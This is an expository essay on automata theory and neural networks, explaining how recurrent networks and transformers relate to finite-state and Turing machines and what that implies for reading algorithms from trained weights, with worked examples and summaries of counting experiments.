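# Do trained neural networks contain readable algorithms? What automata theory and Turing-completeness can and cannot show

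## The machines, the networks and the argument that joins them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are set by a training procedure, not by hand. The procedure changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to those in a set of examples. The trained network may translate text or write code, but nobody wrote down the method it uses.

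Automata theory, the study of abstract machines, suggests one way to think about what a trained network's weights contain. Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of network can do whatever certain abstract machines can do, and people write and read programs for such machines. Some researchers conclude that a trained network is a program, and that someone could in principle read an algorithm from its weights.

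### Two abstract machines

A finite-state machine, or automaton, has a finite set of states and is in exactly one of them at a time. It begins in a starting state and reads a string one symbol at a time. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. Some states are marked as accepting, and the machine accepts the string if it is in one of these after the last symbol. Otherwise, it rejects the string.

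A standard example is the two-state machine for parity, which accepts a string of bits if the string contains an odd number of ones.

| Current state | Next state on reading 0 | Next state on reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even (start) | even | odd |
| odd (accepting) | odd | even |

The machine reads the string 1011 starting in the state "even". The first 1 moves it to "odd", the 0 leaves it there, the next 1 moves it back to "even" and the last 1 to "odd". It accepts the string, which is correct because three is an odd number of ones. The machine never stores the string or the count of ones, so two states are enough for strings of any length.

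Other questions need more memory. To decide whether a string has more ones than zeros, a machine must in effect keep a running difference, which can grow as long as the string does, so no finite set of states can record it. A Turing machine can record it because it adds to a finite-state machine a tape of unlimited length, divided into cells that hold one symbol each. At every step the machine reads the symbol in one cell, and its table gives the next state, the symbol to write in that cell and the direction to move. To compare ones with zeros, it can cross off one of each on every pass along the tape until one kind runs out. Computer scientists use the Turing machine as the standard for what any step-by-step procedure can compute. A system is Turing-complete if, with unlimited time and memory, it can compute whatever a Turing machine can.

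### Two kinds of network

Neural networks consist of units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function to get its activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

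Training usually works by gradient descent, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over many examples. Nobody specifies the method the network should use to produce the desired outputs.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The lecture notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) define the simplest kind by one equation:

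h(t) = σ( V·h(t−1) + W·x(t) + b )

Here x(t) is the current input, h(t−1) is the hidden state after the previous step, and σ is a function such as the ReLU. The weights are the tables of numbers V and W and the list of constants b. The network uses the same weights at every step.

Parity shows what this looks like with actual numbers. Take a recurrent network with two units, u and v, which both start at zero:

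u(t) = ReLU( u(t−1) − 2v(t−1) + x(t) )

v(t) = ReLU( u(t−1) − 2v(t−1) + x(t) − 1 )

The first unit, u, adds the old parity to the new bit. The second, v, is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The new parity is u − 2v, which is 1 for odd and 0 for even. When the old parity and the new bit are both 1, u is 2, so subtracting 2v gives 0. On the input 1011, u − 2v matches the state of the two-state machine after each bit.

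| Symbol read | State of the machine | u and v | u − 2v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | even | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | odd | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0 | odd | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 | even | 2 and 1 | 0 |
| 1 | odd | 1 and 0 | 1 |

These weights come from arithmetic rather than training, and they are about as easy to read as weights can be. Yet two pairs of activations, (0, 0) and (2, 1), correspond to the machine's single state "even", so the match is not one to one. Anyone who started from the network would have to work out that both pairs represent the same state.

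Transformers keep a separate list of activations for every position in the text and pass information between positions by an operation called attention. For each position, the network computes a query and compares it with a key at every position it can access. It then averages further lists of numbers, called values, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query better. A transformer repeats this through a fixed number of layers, with ordinary units in between. Today's large language models are transformers trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. They generate text one token at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next.

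A simple recurrent network therefore compresses all the text it has processed into a hidden state of fixed length, whereas the transformer has what *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) describes as a variable-length hidden state, which grows with the text.

All four systems still have the same form, in which a fixed rule produces the next state from the current state and any input.

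| System | State | Input at each step | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machine | one of finitely many states | the next symbol | the transition table |
| Turing machine | the control state, the tape and the position on it | none (the tape holds the input from the start) | the transition table |
| Recurrent network | the hidden state | the next symbol, as a list of numbers | the update equation with its weights |
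| Transformer writing text | the activations stored for all tokens so far | the latest token | the layers with their weights |

This comparison is as old as the study of neural networks. In *A Logical Calculus of Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) described nets of idealised neurons that either fire or stay silent. They remarked that such a net, with a tape attached, can compute the same numbers as a Turing machine. Kleene treated these nets as a kind of finite automaton in a 1951 working paper, *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, which he revised for publication in 1956. He showed that they can control any behaviour that a digital automaton can.

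### Function, program and algorithm

Two systems can give the same answers but work in quite different ways, so it helps to distinguish three terms. The first is the function, which is the pairing of inputs with outputs. For the addition of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, the function pairs each of the million possible inputs with its sum, such as 358 and 267 with 625.

A lookup table that stores a million answers can compute this function, and so can the carrying procedure that children learn at school. Starting from the right, 8 and 7 make 15, so you write 5 and carry 1; then 5, 6 and the carried 1 make 12, so you write 2 and carry 1; then 3, 2 and 1 make 6. The procedure needs only 200 facts, the sums of two digits with or without a carried 1. For inputs from 0 to 999, the table and the procedure give the same outputs, so testing outputs cannot distinguish them. They differ once an input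 reaches 1,000, because the procedure still works but the table has no entry.

The carrying procedure is an algorithm, meaning a compact method stated as steps on data. A program is more specific because it spells out a computation in full for one kind of machine. The carrying procedure can be written in Python or as a Turing machine's table, and these two programs look nothing alike but implement the same algorithm. The lookup table can also be written as a program, but it is hardly an algorithm in this sense because it is as long as the list of cases it covers.

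Weights can serve as the program. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write the weights of transformers directly, without training. To find the greatest common divisor, the agent chose a version of Euclid's method, which repeatedly replaces a pair of numbers with their difference and the smaller of the two until one of them is zero. The pair 18 and 12 becomes 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6, so the answer is 6. The network implements this with a block of three ReLU units, repeated 1,000 times. The researchers then had a language model describe each finished network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt the network from the description alone. The rebuilt networks answered every held-out test question correctly on all 13 algorithmic tasks, but had on average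 1.74 times as many weights as the originals. The descriptions therefore preserved the methods but not the exact weights. Because the agent wrote in methods that were already known, the experiment shows that weights can hold an algorithm, but not what training puts there.

The difference between stored answers and a method is harder to see from outside in a trained network. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* discusses a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock face with 113 hours. It was trained on around 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right while doing no better than chance on the rest, presumably because it had stored the answers in something like a lookup table. After much longer training it got the remaining pairs right as well, and researchers found in its weights a method that turns numbers into angles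 and adds the angles. Both solutions fit the training examples equally well, so the examples alone cannot determine which one a network will end up with.

### The argument in four steps

The case for reading algorithms from weights runs as follows.

1. Neural networks and the machines of automata theory can simulate one another.
2. So a trained network is a program in an unfamiliar notation.
3. People can read programs.
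4. So people can read learned weights as an algorithm.

Step 1 rests on theorems about simulation, in which one machine reproduces the behaviour of another, in its outputs or step by step, under a stated encoding. Svete and Cotterell (2023) note that earlier work has connected both recurrent networks and transformers with finite-state automata, with automata that can also count, and with Turing machines. Every such result has conditions, mainly about how precisely the network stores its numbers and how many steps it may take. Merrill points out that a simple recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine if it has unlimited precision and can keep computing after the input ends. With bounded precision and one step per input symbol, it can do no more than a finite-state machine. Step 1 therefore needs a theorem whose conditions real networks meet.

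The argument also needs a result that goes from a given network to a machine, because it is about the weights that training actually reaches. Thomas (2025), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, quotes a much-repeated remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that recurrent networks can simulate arbitrary programs "with proper weights". Karpathy was describing weights that exist somewhere among all the possible settings, which is different from showing that a particular trained network has them.

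Step 2 has a weak reading and a strong one. Olah's informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled program, which is the machine instructions a computer runs rather than the source code a programmer writes. The architecture corresponds to the processor, and the activations to the contents of memory. On the weak reading, this comparison holds for any network, even one with random weights, because the architecture and weights together completely specify a computation.

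*Deep learning as program synthesis* calls the weak reading trivial and makes the stronger claim that training discovers an effective program within the architecture, much as an engineer configures a generic chip into a particular circuit. The essay defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which works on only a few inputs. Without that limit, one piece could take in the whole input and would amount to a lookup table. Step 2 supports the argument only under the strong reading, which requires some evidence that training tends to find such solutions.

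Step 3 depends largely on which programs and which readers are meant. A programmer reading source code has names for the variables and usually some comments. Someone who reverse engineers a compiled program has neither, and must first work out which parts of memory belong together and what they stand for. As Olah remarks, a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. He still thinks compiled programs can be understood, because code describes a program's behaviour without listing every input, and people have eventually understood even large ones. He also expects understanding a network to be at least as hard. Step 3 therefore requires programs of manageable size, made of parts that a person can understand separately, and enough time to study them.

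Step 4 is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs by the computation that its weights and activations perform. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines the field as reverse engineering learned weights into algorithms that humans can interpret. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, the speaker points out that with ordinary software, somebody wrote source code before a machine compiled it. Training goes straight from an objective to the weights, so there is no source code to recover, and researchers can only construct something like it.

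Step 4 requires three things. First, the weights must actually carry out a compact algorithm, and establishing this requires an account of what it means for a network to implement one. Second, researchers must find the units in which to describe the algorithm. Because many individual neurons make no sense on their own, as Olah notes, researchers use features, the basic pieces of information that a network represents. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the notion of a feature central yet elusive. Third, researchers need a way to test whether the description matches what happens inside the network as well as its outputs. A carrying procedure would perfectly describe the outputs of a million-entry addition table, but not how the table produces them.

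## Recurrent networks as finite-state machines and as Turing machines

The claim that networks and machines can simulate one another rests largely on two old constructions. One turns any finite-state machine into a recurrent network, and the other does the same for any Turing machine. Both give the weights explicitly, so we can check exactly what each requires of the network.

### One unit for each state and symbol

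Svete and Cotterell, in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, trace the first construction to Marvin Minsky's 1954 work. The construction uses threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The network has one unit for each pair of state and symbol. Exactly one unit is on at any time, indicating the machine's current state and the symbol that took it there.

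The parity machine has two states and two symbols, so it needs four units. Call them E0, E1, O0 and O1, where E1 stands for "the state is even and the last symbol was 1". A unit should switch on if two things are true: the previous state leads to this unit's state, and this unit's symbol has just arrived. Each of these adds 1 to the sum, and a constant of −1 ensures that one alone is not enough. For instance, the machine enters "even" on reading a 1 only if it was in "odd" before, so E1 receives a weight of 1 from both O0 and O1. Writing H for the threshold function, and [x = 1] for a number that is 1 if the current symbol is 1 and 0 otherwise, the whole network is:

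E0(t) = H( E0(t−1) + E1(t−1) + [x = 0] − 1 )

E1(t) = H( O0(t−1) + O1(t−1) + [x = 1] − 1 )

O0(t) = H( O0(t−1) + O1(t−1) + [x = 0] − 1 )

O1(t) = H( E0(t−1) + E1(t−1) + [x = 1] − 1 )

The network starts with E0 on. The table gives the four sums, before the threshold, as it reads the string 101.

| Symbol read | E0 | E1 | O0 | O1 | Unit that switches on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | | E0 |
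| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | O1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | O0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | E1 |

The final state is "even", which is right for a string with two ones. The same construction works for any finite-state machine, and it needs very little numerical precision because every activation is 0 or 1.

Converting a threshold network to a finite-state machine is even easier. A network with D threshold units has at most 2^D hidden states, and the current hidden state and the next symbol together determine the next hidden state. The network is therefore already a finite-state machine, though its states are unlabeled.

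A language model gives a probability to every possible next symbol and, by multiplying these, to every string, rather than only accepting or rejecting strings. The corresponding machine is a probabilistic automaton, which has a probability on each transition and a probability of stopping in each state. Svete and Cotterell give a small example that writes strings of a's and b's. It writes an a and moves from the first state to a second with probability 0.6. In the second state, it writes a b and stays with probability 0.1, or writes an a and moves to a third state with probability 0.9. It stops in the third state with probability 0.3. The string aba therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.0162.

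To copy a deterministic probabilistic automaton, in which the current state and the symbol determine the next state, Svete and Cotterell add an output table to Minsky's network. Only one unit is on at a time, so multiplying the units' values by the table selects the column of next-symbol probabilities for the current state. They prove that language models built on threshold networks can express exactly the distributions that these automata can. Nondeterministic automata, which may go to several states from the same state and symbol, can express some distributions that these networks cannot.

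Probabilities also make the networks bigger. For machines that only accept or reject, earlier work had shown that the number of units need only grow with the square root of the number of states. Svete and Cotterell prove that this is not always enough for probabilistic machines, because each state can have its own unrelated set of probabilities and the network must represent all of them.

### A tape inside two numbers

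A finite number of threshold units cannot store an unlimited tape. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag instead used units whose activations can be any fraction between 0 and 1, and stored the tape in the digits of those fractions. Their units apply the function s(x), which returns 0 if x is below 0, x if it is between 0 and 1, and 1 if it is above 1.

The basic component is a stack, a store in which only the most recently added item is accessible. To store a stack of bits in a single number q, write q in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 in the stack and the digit 3 for each 1. The top of the stack is the first digit after the point, and an empty stack is 0. Three formulas then do everything a stack needs:

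top = s( 4q − 2 )

pop: new q = 4q − 2·top − 1

push b: new q = q/4 + (2b + 1)/4

For example, a stack with a 1 above a 0 has the value 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The formula for the top gives s(13/4 − 2) = s(5/4) = 1, which is correct. Popping gives 13/4 − 2 − 1 = 1/4, the code for a stack holding a single 0. Pushing the 1 back gives 1/16 + 3/4 = 13/16, the original value.

The digits 1 and 3 allow a single unit to distinguish a 0 on top of the stack from a 1. In ordinary binary, a stack with a 0 on top of many ones has almost the same value as a stack with just a 1 on it, so no unit with fixed weights could reliably separate them. With the digits 1 and 3, a stack with 0 on top always has a value between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4. Because of this gap, s(4q − 2) is exactly 0 in the first case and exactly 1 in the second.

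Two stacks can represent the machine's tape, one holding the cells to the left of the current position and the other the cells to the right, each with the nearest cell on top. Suppose the left stack holds a 0 (value 1/4), the current cell holds a 1, the right stack holds a 1 (value 3/4), and the machine's rule is to write a 0 and move right. The network pushes the new 0 onto the left stack, whose value becomes 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. It then pops the 1 from the right stack and makes it the current symbol, leaving the right stack empty, with value 0.

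The network also has to choose the right entry in the machine's table. Yang, in *Turing Machines and RNNs*, does this with a formula that works as an "if": ReLU(t + b − 1) equals t when b is 1 and equals 0 when b is 0, as long as t lies between 0 and 1. Yang's network computes one such term for every entry in the table and adds them up. The current state and symbol switch on a single term, and all the others contribute nothing. (Yang stores the stacks slightly differently, in base 3 with one number for each kind of symbol, but the idea is the same.)

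A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then imitates it, much as a computer runs whatever program someone loads. A network that simulates a universal machine can therefore run any program without changing its weights. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, built such a network with fewer than 100,000 units, but they later noted that the way it stored the tape made it exponentially slower than the machine it simulated. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) reduced the size to about 1,000 units and made the running time proportional to that of the Turing machine. The journal version gives 886 units. Current networks are typically far larger, so size is not what keeps real networks from simulating a Turing machine.

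### What the proof needs

The proof puts three conditions on the network. The weights must be rational numbers (ordinary fractions), and the formulas above meet this condition because they use only values like 4, −2 and 1/4. Merrill names the other two conditions. The network needs unlimited precision, because a longer tape requires more digits, and unlimited time after the input ends.

The precision condition requires two bits of precision for each stored bit, because the base-4 digits 1 and 3 are 01 and 11 in binary. The common 32-bit number format has 24 bits for the digits themselves, called the significand. A stack in this format can therefore hold about 12 symbols before rounding begins to destroy the ones at the bottom. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, put the limit at roughly 15 zeros, which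 is slightly high if only the significand counts. The 64-bit format has a 53-bit significand and holds 26 symbols. A tape of a million symbols would need activations with two million bits.

Errors are a further problem, because each pop multiplies both q and any error in it by 4. An error of one part in ten million, which is about what 32-bit numbers give, grows to more than a third after 11 pops, and that is larger than the gap that separates a 0 from a 1. If the tape can be of any length, the construction tolerates no noise, because enough pops will make even the smallest error too large.

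Weiss and colleagues argue that networks in actual use are very different from this. They cite evidence that networks still perform competitively with weights of only 4 bits, so it is unlikely that they depend on information stored many digits into a number. A recurrent network that processes language also usually takes one step for each item it reads and has to answer immediately, so it doesn't meet the time condition either. Weiss and colleagues also think training is unlikely ever to find such carefully balanced weights.

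### Weights with infinitely many digits

The result changes again if the weights can be any real numbers, including those whose digits go on forever without a pattern. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog computation via neural networks*, show that such networks can solve any yes-or-no problem on finite inputs if they may take exponential time. This includes problems that no Turing machine can solve, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

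Yang explains how this is possible. Listing the members of any set of strings from shortest to longest, with a separator between them, gives one infinite sequence of symbols, which the stack code can store as the digits of real-valued weights. The weights therefore contain all the answers from the start, and the network only has to search for them. To decide whether an input belongs to the set, it compares the input with each string on the list, accepting if it finds a match and rejecting once the listed strings are longer than the input. The search can take so long because the list may contain exponentially many strings of each length.

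If running time can grow only polynomially with input length n (as n² or n³, for instance), real-valued networks have limits, though they are still more powerful than Turing machines. Siegelmann and Sontag match their power to that of non-uniform circuits, which are families with a separate circuit for each input length and no requirement that a single procedure can produce them all. The extra power again comes from weights with infinitely many digits, since one such weight can store different extra information, called advice, for every input length.

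The theorem is mathematically sound, but its application to physical machines is disputed. To benefit from it, a builder would have to set the physical quantity representing a weight correctly to infinitely many digits and keep it there, and a device would have to read digits far below any realistic level of noise. If the quantity were cut off after finitely many digits, the weight would be rational and an ordinary Turing machine could simulate the network. The digits would also need a source other than a computer program, because no program could calculate them for a problem that no program can solve. Yang calls the result purely theoretical. It does not apply to networks trained on digital computers, because their weights always have finitely many digits.

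### Fixed precision

A recurrent network that stores each activation in a fixed number of bits has a finite number of hidden states, whatever kind of units it uses. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, state as a proposition that a recurrent network with D activations of k bits each is a finite-state machine with 2^(kD) states. For any network of useful size, that is far too many states to write down.

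The reverse also holds for simple recurrent networks with finite precision. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that they recognise exactly the same sets of strings as finite-state machines. Its construction of a network from a machine uses one ReLU unit for each pair of state and symbol, as Minsky's did with threshold units. Adding external memory does not make these networks more powerful unless the memory can grow. The neural Turing machine, for instance, is a network that can read and write an external memory. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) points out that with finite precision it is no more powerful than a finite-state machine, because its memory does not grow with the input.

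This theorem partly supports step 1 of the argument. Real recurrent networks meet its conditions, and it covers any network that training produces, not only specially constructed ones. But the machine it gives has an enormous table, and the theorem doesn't show whether a shorter method underlies that table.

### Why some networks can count

Fixed precision makes all recurrent networks finite-state machines, but it does not make them all alike. The clearest difference is in counting. A standard test is the set of strings written aⁿbⁿ, which consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Recognising them, like comparing ones with zeros, is beyond any finite-state machine. A machine with one counter can do it easily by adding 1 for each a, subtracting 1 for each b and checking that it ends at zero. (It also needs a state to check that no a comes after a b.)

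The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a memory cell that follows the rule

c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·g

Here f and i are "gates", values between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. The proposed change g lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1, the cell changes by g, so g = 1 adds one and g = −1 subtracts one. If f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its value, and if both gates are 0, it resets to zero. Weiss and colleagues note that these settings are fairly easy to reach and hold because they are at the extremes of the gates' range.

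The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative of the LSTM with a seemingly small difference. Its rule is

h(t) = z·h(t−1) + (1 − z)·g

This is a weighted average of the old value and a proposal between −1 and 1, so the result always stays in that range. The classic simple recurrent network has the same limit because it passes every sum through tanh, a function whose output is always between −1 and 1. To count to a thousand, such a network must fit a thousand distinguishable values into that range. A simple network with ReLU units does not have this limit and can count with a pair of units, but it is notoriously hard to train.

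A squashed network might instead count in binary, using the sign of each unit as one binary digit. Weiss and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network cannot do this with three or more digits if the counter must go up on one symbol and down on another. In these networks, each symbol adds a fixed amount to a unit's sum, regardless of the hidden state. With three digits, going up from 001 gives 010 and going down gives 000, so the "up" symbol must add more to the middle unit's sum than the "down" symbol does. But going up from 011 gives 100 and going down gives 010, so the "up" symbol must add less. No fixed amounts can meet both requirements. Minsky's construction avoids this problem by giving every count its own units, but it cannot count past the highest number that has them.

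Strictly speaking, an LSTM with 32-bit numbers is also a finite-state machine, because its cell stops increasing at 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. The literature uses "finite precision" more loosely. Merrill, for example, allows the number of bits to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, which is just enough to store a count. Under that assumption, an LSTM can count without limit, while simple recurrent networks and GRUs remain finite-state machines in his analysis.

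### The counting experiments

Weiss and colleagues trained 10-dimensional LSTMs and GRUs to tell aⁿbⁿ from similar strings, using training examples up to n = 100. They did the same for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which needs two counters, with examples up to n = 50.

| Test | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | correct up to n = 256 | accepts one b too many from n = 39, and rejects correct strings above n = 198 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | correct up to n = 100 | accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's, and rejects correct strings above n = 63 |
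| Accuracy on 1,000 test strings of aⁿbⁿ and near misses | 100% | 87.0% |
| The same for aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 98.6% | 86.9% |

In the activations of the LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, two dimensions clearly rose and fell as the two counters should, while Weiss and colleagues could find no clear pattern in the GRU's. The LSTM's counters were inexact, however, because its gates came close to 1 without reaching it. It might add 0.99 for each a and subtract only 0.98 for each b, so a string with 100 of each would leave the counter at 1 instead of 0, which is enough for a wrong answer. These accumulated errors eventually made the LSTM fail, long before it ran out of numerical precision.

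In Merrill's own experiments, networks that in theory should not be able to count did so. He trained three kinds of network, each with only two hidden units, to predict the next symbol in strings of the form aⁿbⁿc, with n from 5 to 1,000, and then tested them with n from 2,000 to 2,200. A network can get the final c right, without also predicting it too early, only if it has kept count. The simple recurrent network scored 100 per cent and the other two 99.9 per cent.

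They stopped doing so when Merrill added a little random noise to the activations. The LSTM stayed at 99.9 per cent, while the simple network fell to 49.9 per cent and the GRU to 53.9 per cent. Both still got every final c right, which would fit a network predicting c after nearly every b. The simple network and the GRU seem to have stored their counts as tiny differences between activations, which the noise erased. Merrill suspects that the networks in the earlier experiments did worse because they learned only from accept-or-reject labels, which may be a harder way to learn long strings than predicting each symbol.

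These experiments support the theory's account of which networks can count robustly, but they don't show that it captures everything a trained network can do on a given range of lengths, because ordinary 32-bit precision also allows fragile solutions.

### Ranking the architectures by memory

The analysis behind these predictions replaces each network with its saturated form, an idealised version that the network approaches as all its weights are multiplied by a larger and larger number. This scaling pushes every gate and squashing function to one of its extremes, so the network behaves like a discrete machine with a countable number of configurations it can reach after n symbols. The logarithm of that number is its memory in bits.

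Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) used this method to rank recurrent networks in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, and *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) gives the same figures for memory. The ranking includes the quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), a relative of the LSTM that needs less computation and whose gates depend only on the last few input symbols.

| Saturated network | Memory after n symbols | What it can keep track of |
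|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, GRU | constant | one of finitely many states |
| QRNN | proportional to log n | counts that it cannot check while reading |
| LSTM | proportional to log n | counts that it can check while reading |
| Recurrent network with a stack | proportional to n | the entire input |

Counting is useful, but it is not enough to recognise palindromes with a marker in the middle, such as abbxbba, because the machine must remember the whole first half. A machine with four states and two counters can be in at most 4 × (2n + 1)² configurations after n symbols, which is 2,500 for n = 12. There are 4,096 strings of 12 a's and b's, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same configuration, and it cannot tell them apart afterwards. With more counters or states, the same problem occurs at longer strings. A machine with a stack can recognise these palindromes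 by pushing the first half and popping it while reading the second.

The QRNN and the LSTM have the same amount of memory in this ranking, but they can use it differently. Suppose the task is to accept any string that begins with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, whatever comes afterwards. An LSTM can detect when its counter returns to zero and record this permanently, but a one-layer QRNN cannot, because its updates never depend on its own counts. Merrill and colleagues prove this by moving a single b from one block of the string to a later one. The QRNN makes the same updates in a different order and ends in the same state, so no processing at the output can tell the two strings apart, although only the original should be accepted.

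Merrill and colleagues tested this prediction on networks trained with strings of up to 64 symbols. The paper's first set of results mistakenly used a weaker version of the QRNN. In the corrected results, which appear in an appendix, the one-layer QRNN did worse than the LSTM and a two-layer QRNN, as predicted. On an easier task, accepting strings in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by less than five, all the networks scored 100 per cent at length 64, but the one-layer QRNN's accuracy fell sooner as the strings got longer. They give little weight to the perfect scores at the training length because the difference between the two counts rarely grows large in short random strings, so a network with a modest number of states can do well without counting.

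Even a network with enough memory for a task may not learn to do it on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Merrill trained LSTMs, with and without attention, to reverse strings of about 10 bits and tested them on strings of about 50. Attention gives the network access to its earlier states, so it has enough memory to reverse a string of any length. The LSTM with attention scored 100 per cent on strings of the training length but only 51.7 per cent on the longer ones, about the same as the LSTM without attention.

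### Laptops are finite too

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is also a finite-state machine, because it has only about 128 billion bits, but nobody would explain a spreadsheet program with a table of 2 to the power of 128 billion states. If the Turing machine is a good model of a laptop, it may also be a good model of a recurrent network.

The reply is right that finiteness alone does not decide whether a Turing machine is a useful model of a device. It is a useful idealisation of a laptop because the laptop's programs do not depend on how much memory it has. The same sorting program handles ten names or ten million, and if the list is too long, adding memory fixes the problem without changing the program. The program also runs for as many steps as the list requires. A description that ignores the limits on memory and time is therefore more informative about the program than one that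 includes them.

For networks too, the idealisation is useful if the same weights would handle longer inputs when given more precision or memory, and if the network can take extra steps when a problem needs them. Siegelmann and Sontag's network meets both conditions, so calling it a Turing machine is as reasonable as calling a laptop one. Moving from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raises the capacity of each of its stacks from 12 symbols to 26 without changing the weights.

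An LSTM with perfectly saturated gates satisfies the memory condition, because the same weights could count to 2⁵³ with 64-bit numbers. A counter machine therefore describes it better than a finite-state table with millions of states, although the table would be strictly accurate. For the LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained, the counter machine is a good approximation up to about n = 256. More precision would not extend that range, because the errors came from the gates. The GRU in the same experiment made errors within its training range, so a counter machine would be the wrong description of it.

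Each of these trained networks had to stop when its input ended, so none could take extra steps. Weiss and colleagues point out that two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine if time is unlimited. An idealised LSTM therefore has enough memory to simulate any Turing machine, and only the limit on steps prevents it from doing so.

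## Transformers, written reasoning and agents as machines

A transformer processes all positions in the text at once. Within one pass, information moves only upwards through its layers. Layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed at any earlier position, but layer 4 cannot use what layer 5 computed. The number of layers therefore sets the longest chain of dependent steps, however long the text is. A recurrent network makes 1,000 updates in a row to read 1,000 symbols, while a 12-layer transformer has only 12 layers to do the same work.

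A transformer can return results from its upper layers to the bottom layer only through the tokens it writes. The activations it keeps for earlier tokens save time but add no information, because anyone with the text and the weights could recompute them. What a transformer can compute therefore depends heavily on how much it may write before it answers.

### What one pass can compute

Theorists usually model a single pass of a transformer as a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates without loops. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. A threshold circuit may use gates that take any number of inputs and output 1 if most of them are 1. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can reproduce one pass of any transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length.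 Such circuits can add, multiply and sort. Most theorists believe that they cannot do some simple step-by-step tasks, but nobody has proved it.

With fixed precision, the limits are stricter and do not rest on an unproved belief. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that such transformers recognise only some of the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that finite-state machines can recognise. Their own model uses unique hard attention, in which each position copies information from the single position that matches its query best. It has no position numbers and knows only which positions come before or after which. It recognises exactly the star-free languages, the ones a regular expression can define without the star, an operator that means "repeat any number of times". (The expression may use "and" and "not" instead.)

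The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language. A string is in the language if it ends in b, every b comes right after an a, and every a comes right after a b unless it starts the string. A transformer can check all these conditions at once because each involves only a symbol and its neighbour.

The even-length strings aa, aaaa, aaaaaa and so on do not form a star-free language, although a two-state machine recognises them. To see why the transformer fails, suppose that each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in a language model. Because all the symbols are the same, after one attention layer only the first position differs from the rest, as it has nothing to attend to. After two layers the second position may differ as well, and after L layers all positions beyond the Lth have identical activations. In a 12-layer network, the last a of a string of 100 has the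 same activations as the last a of a string of 101, so the network must give both strings the same answer.

This failure depends on the assumptions. A position signal that alternated between two values would solve the problem. More precision helps with the harder parity problem, in which the ones can be anywhere in the string. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that one layer is enough if precision grows with the logarithm of the string's length. Attention adds up the ones, and the units after it convert the total to odd or even. Recurrent networks can recognise every regular language at fixed precision. By this measure they are strictly stronger than transformers, although transformers can describe some languages far more compactly.

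### Programs written for transformers

Transition tables are an awkward way to describe a machine that looks at every position at once. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav proposed a small programming language, RASP, whose operations mirror those of a transformer. This RASP program decides whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros:

```
everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)
share = aggregate(everywhere, indicator(tokens == "1"))
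answer = share > 0.5
```

The operation "select" chooses which positions each position reads. Here the test is whether 1 equals 1, which is always true, so every position reads the whole string. "Aggregate" then averages a value over the chosen positions, as attention does. The last line works on each position separately, like the feed-forward units between attention layers. For the string 10110, the share of 1s is 3/5 and the answer is yes.

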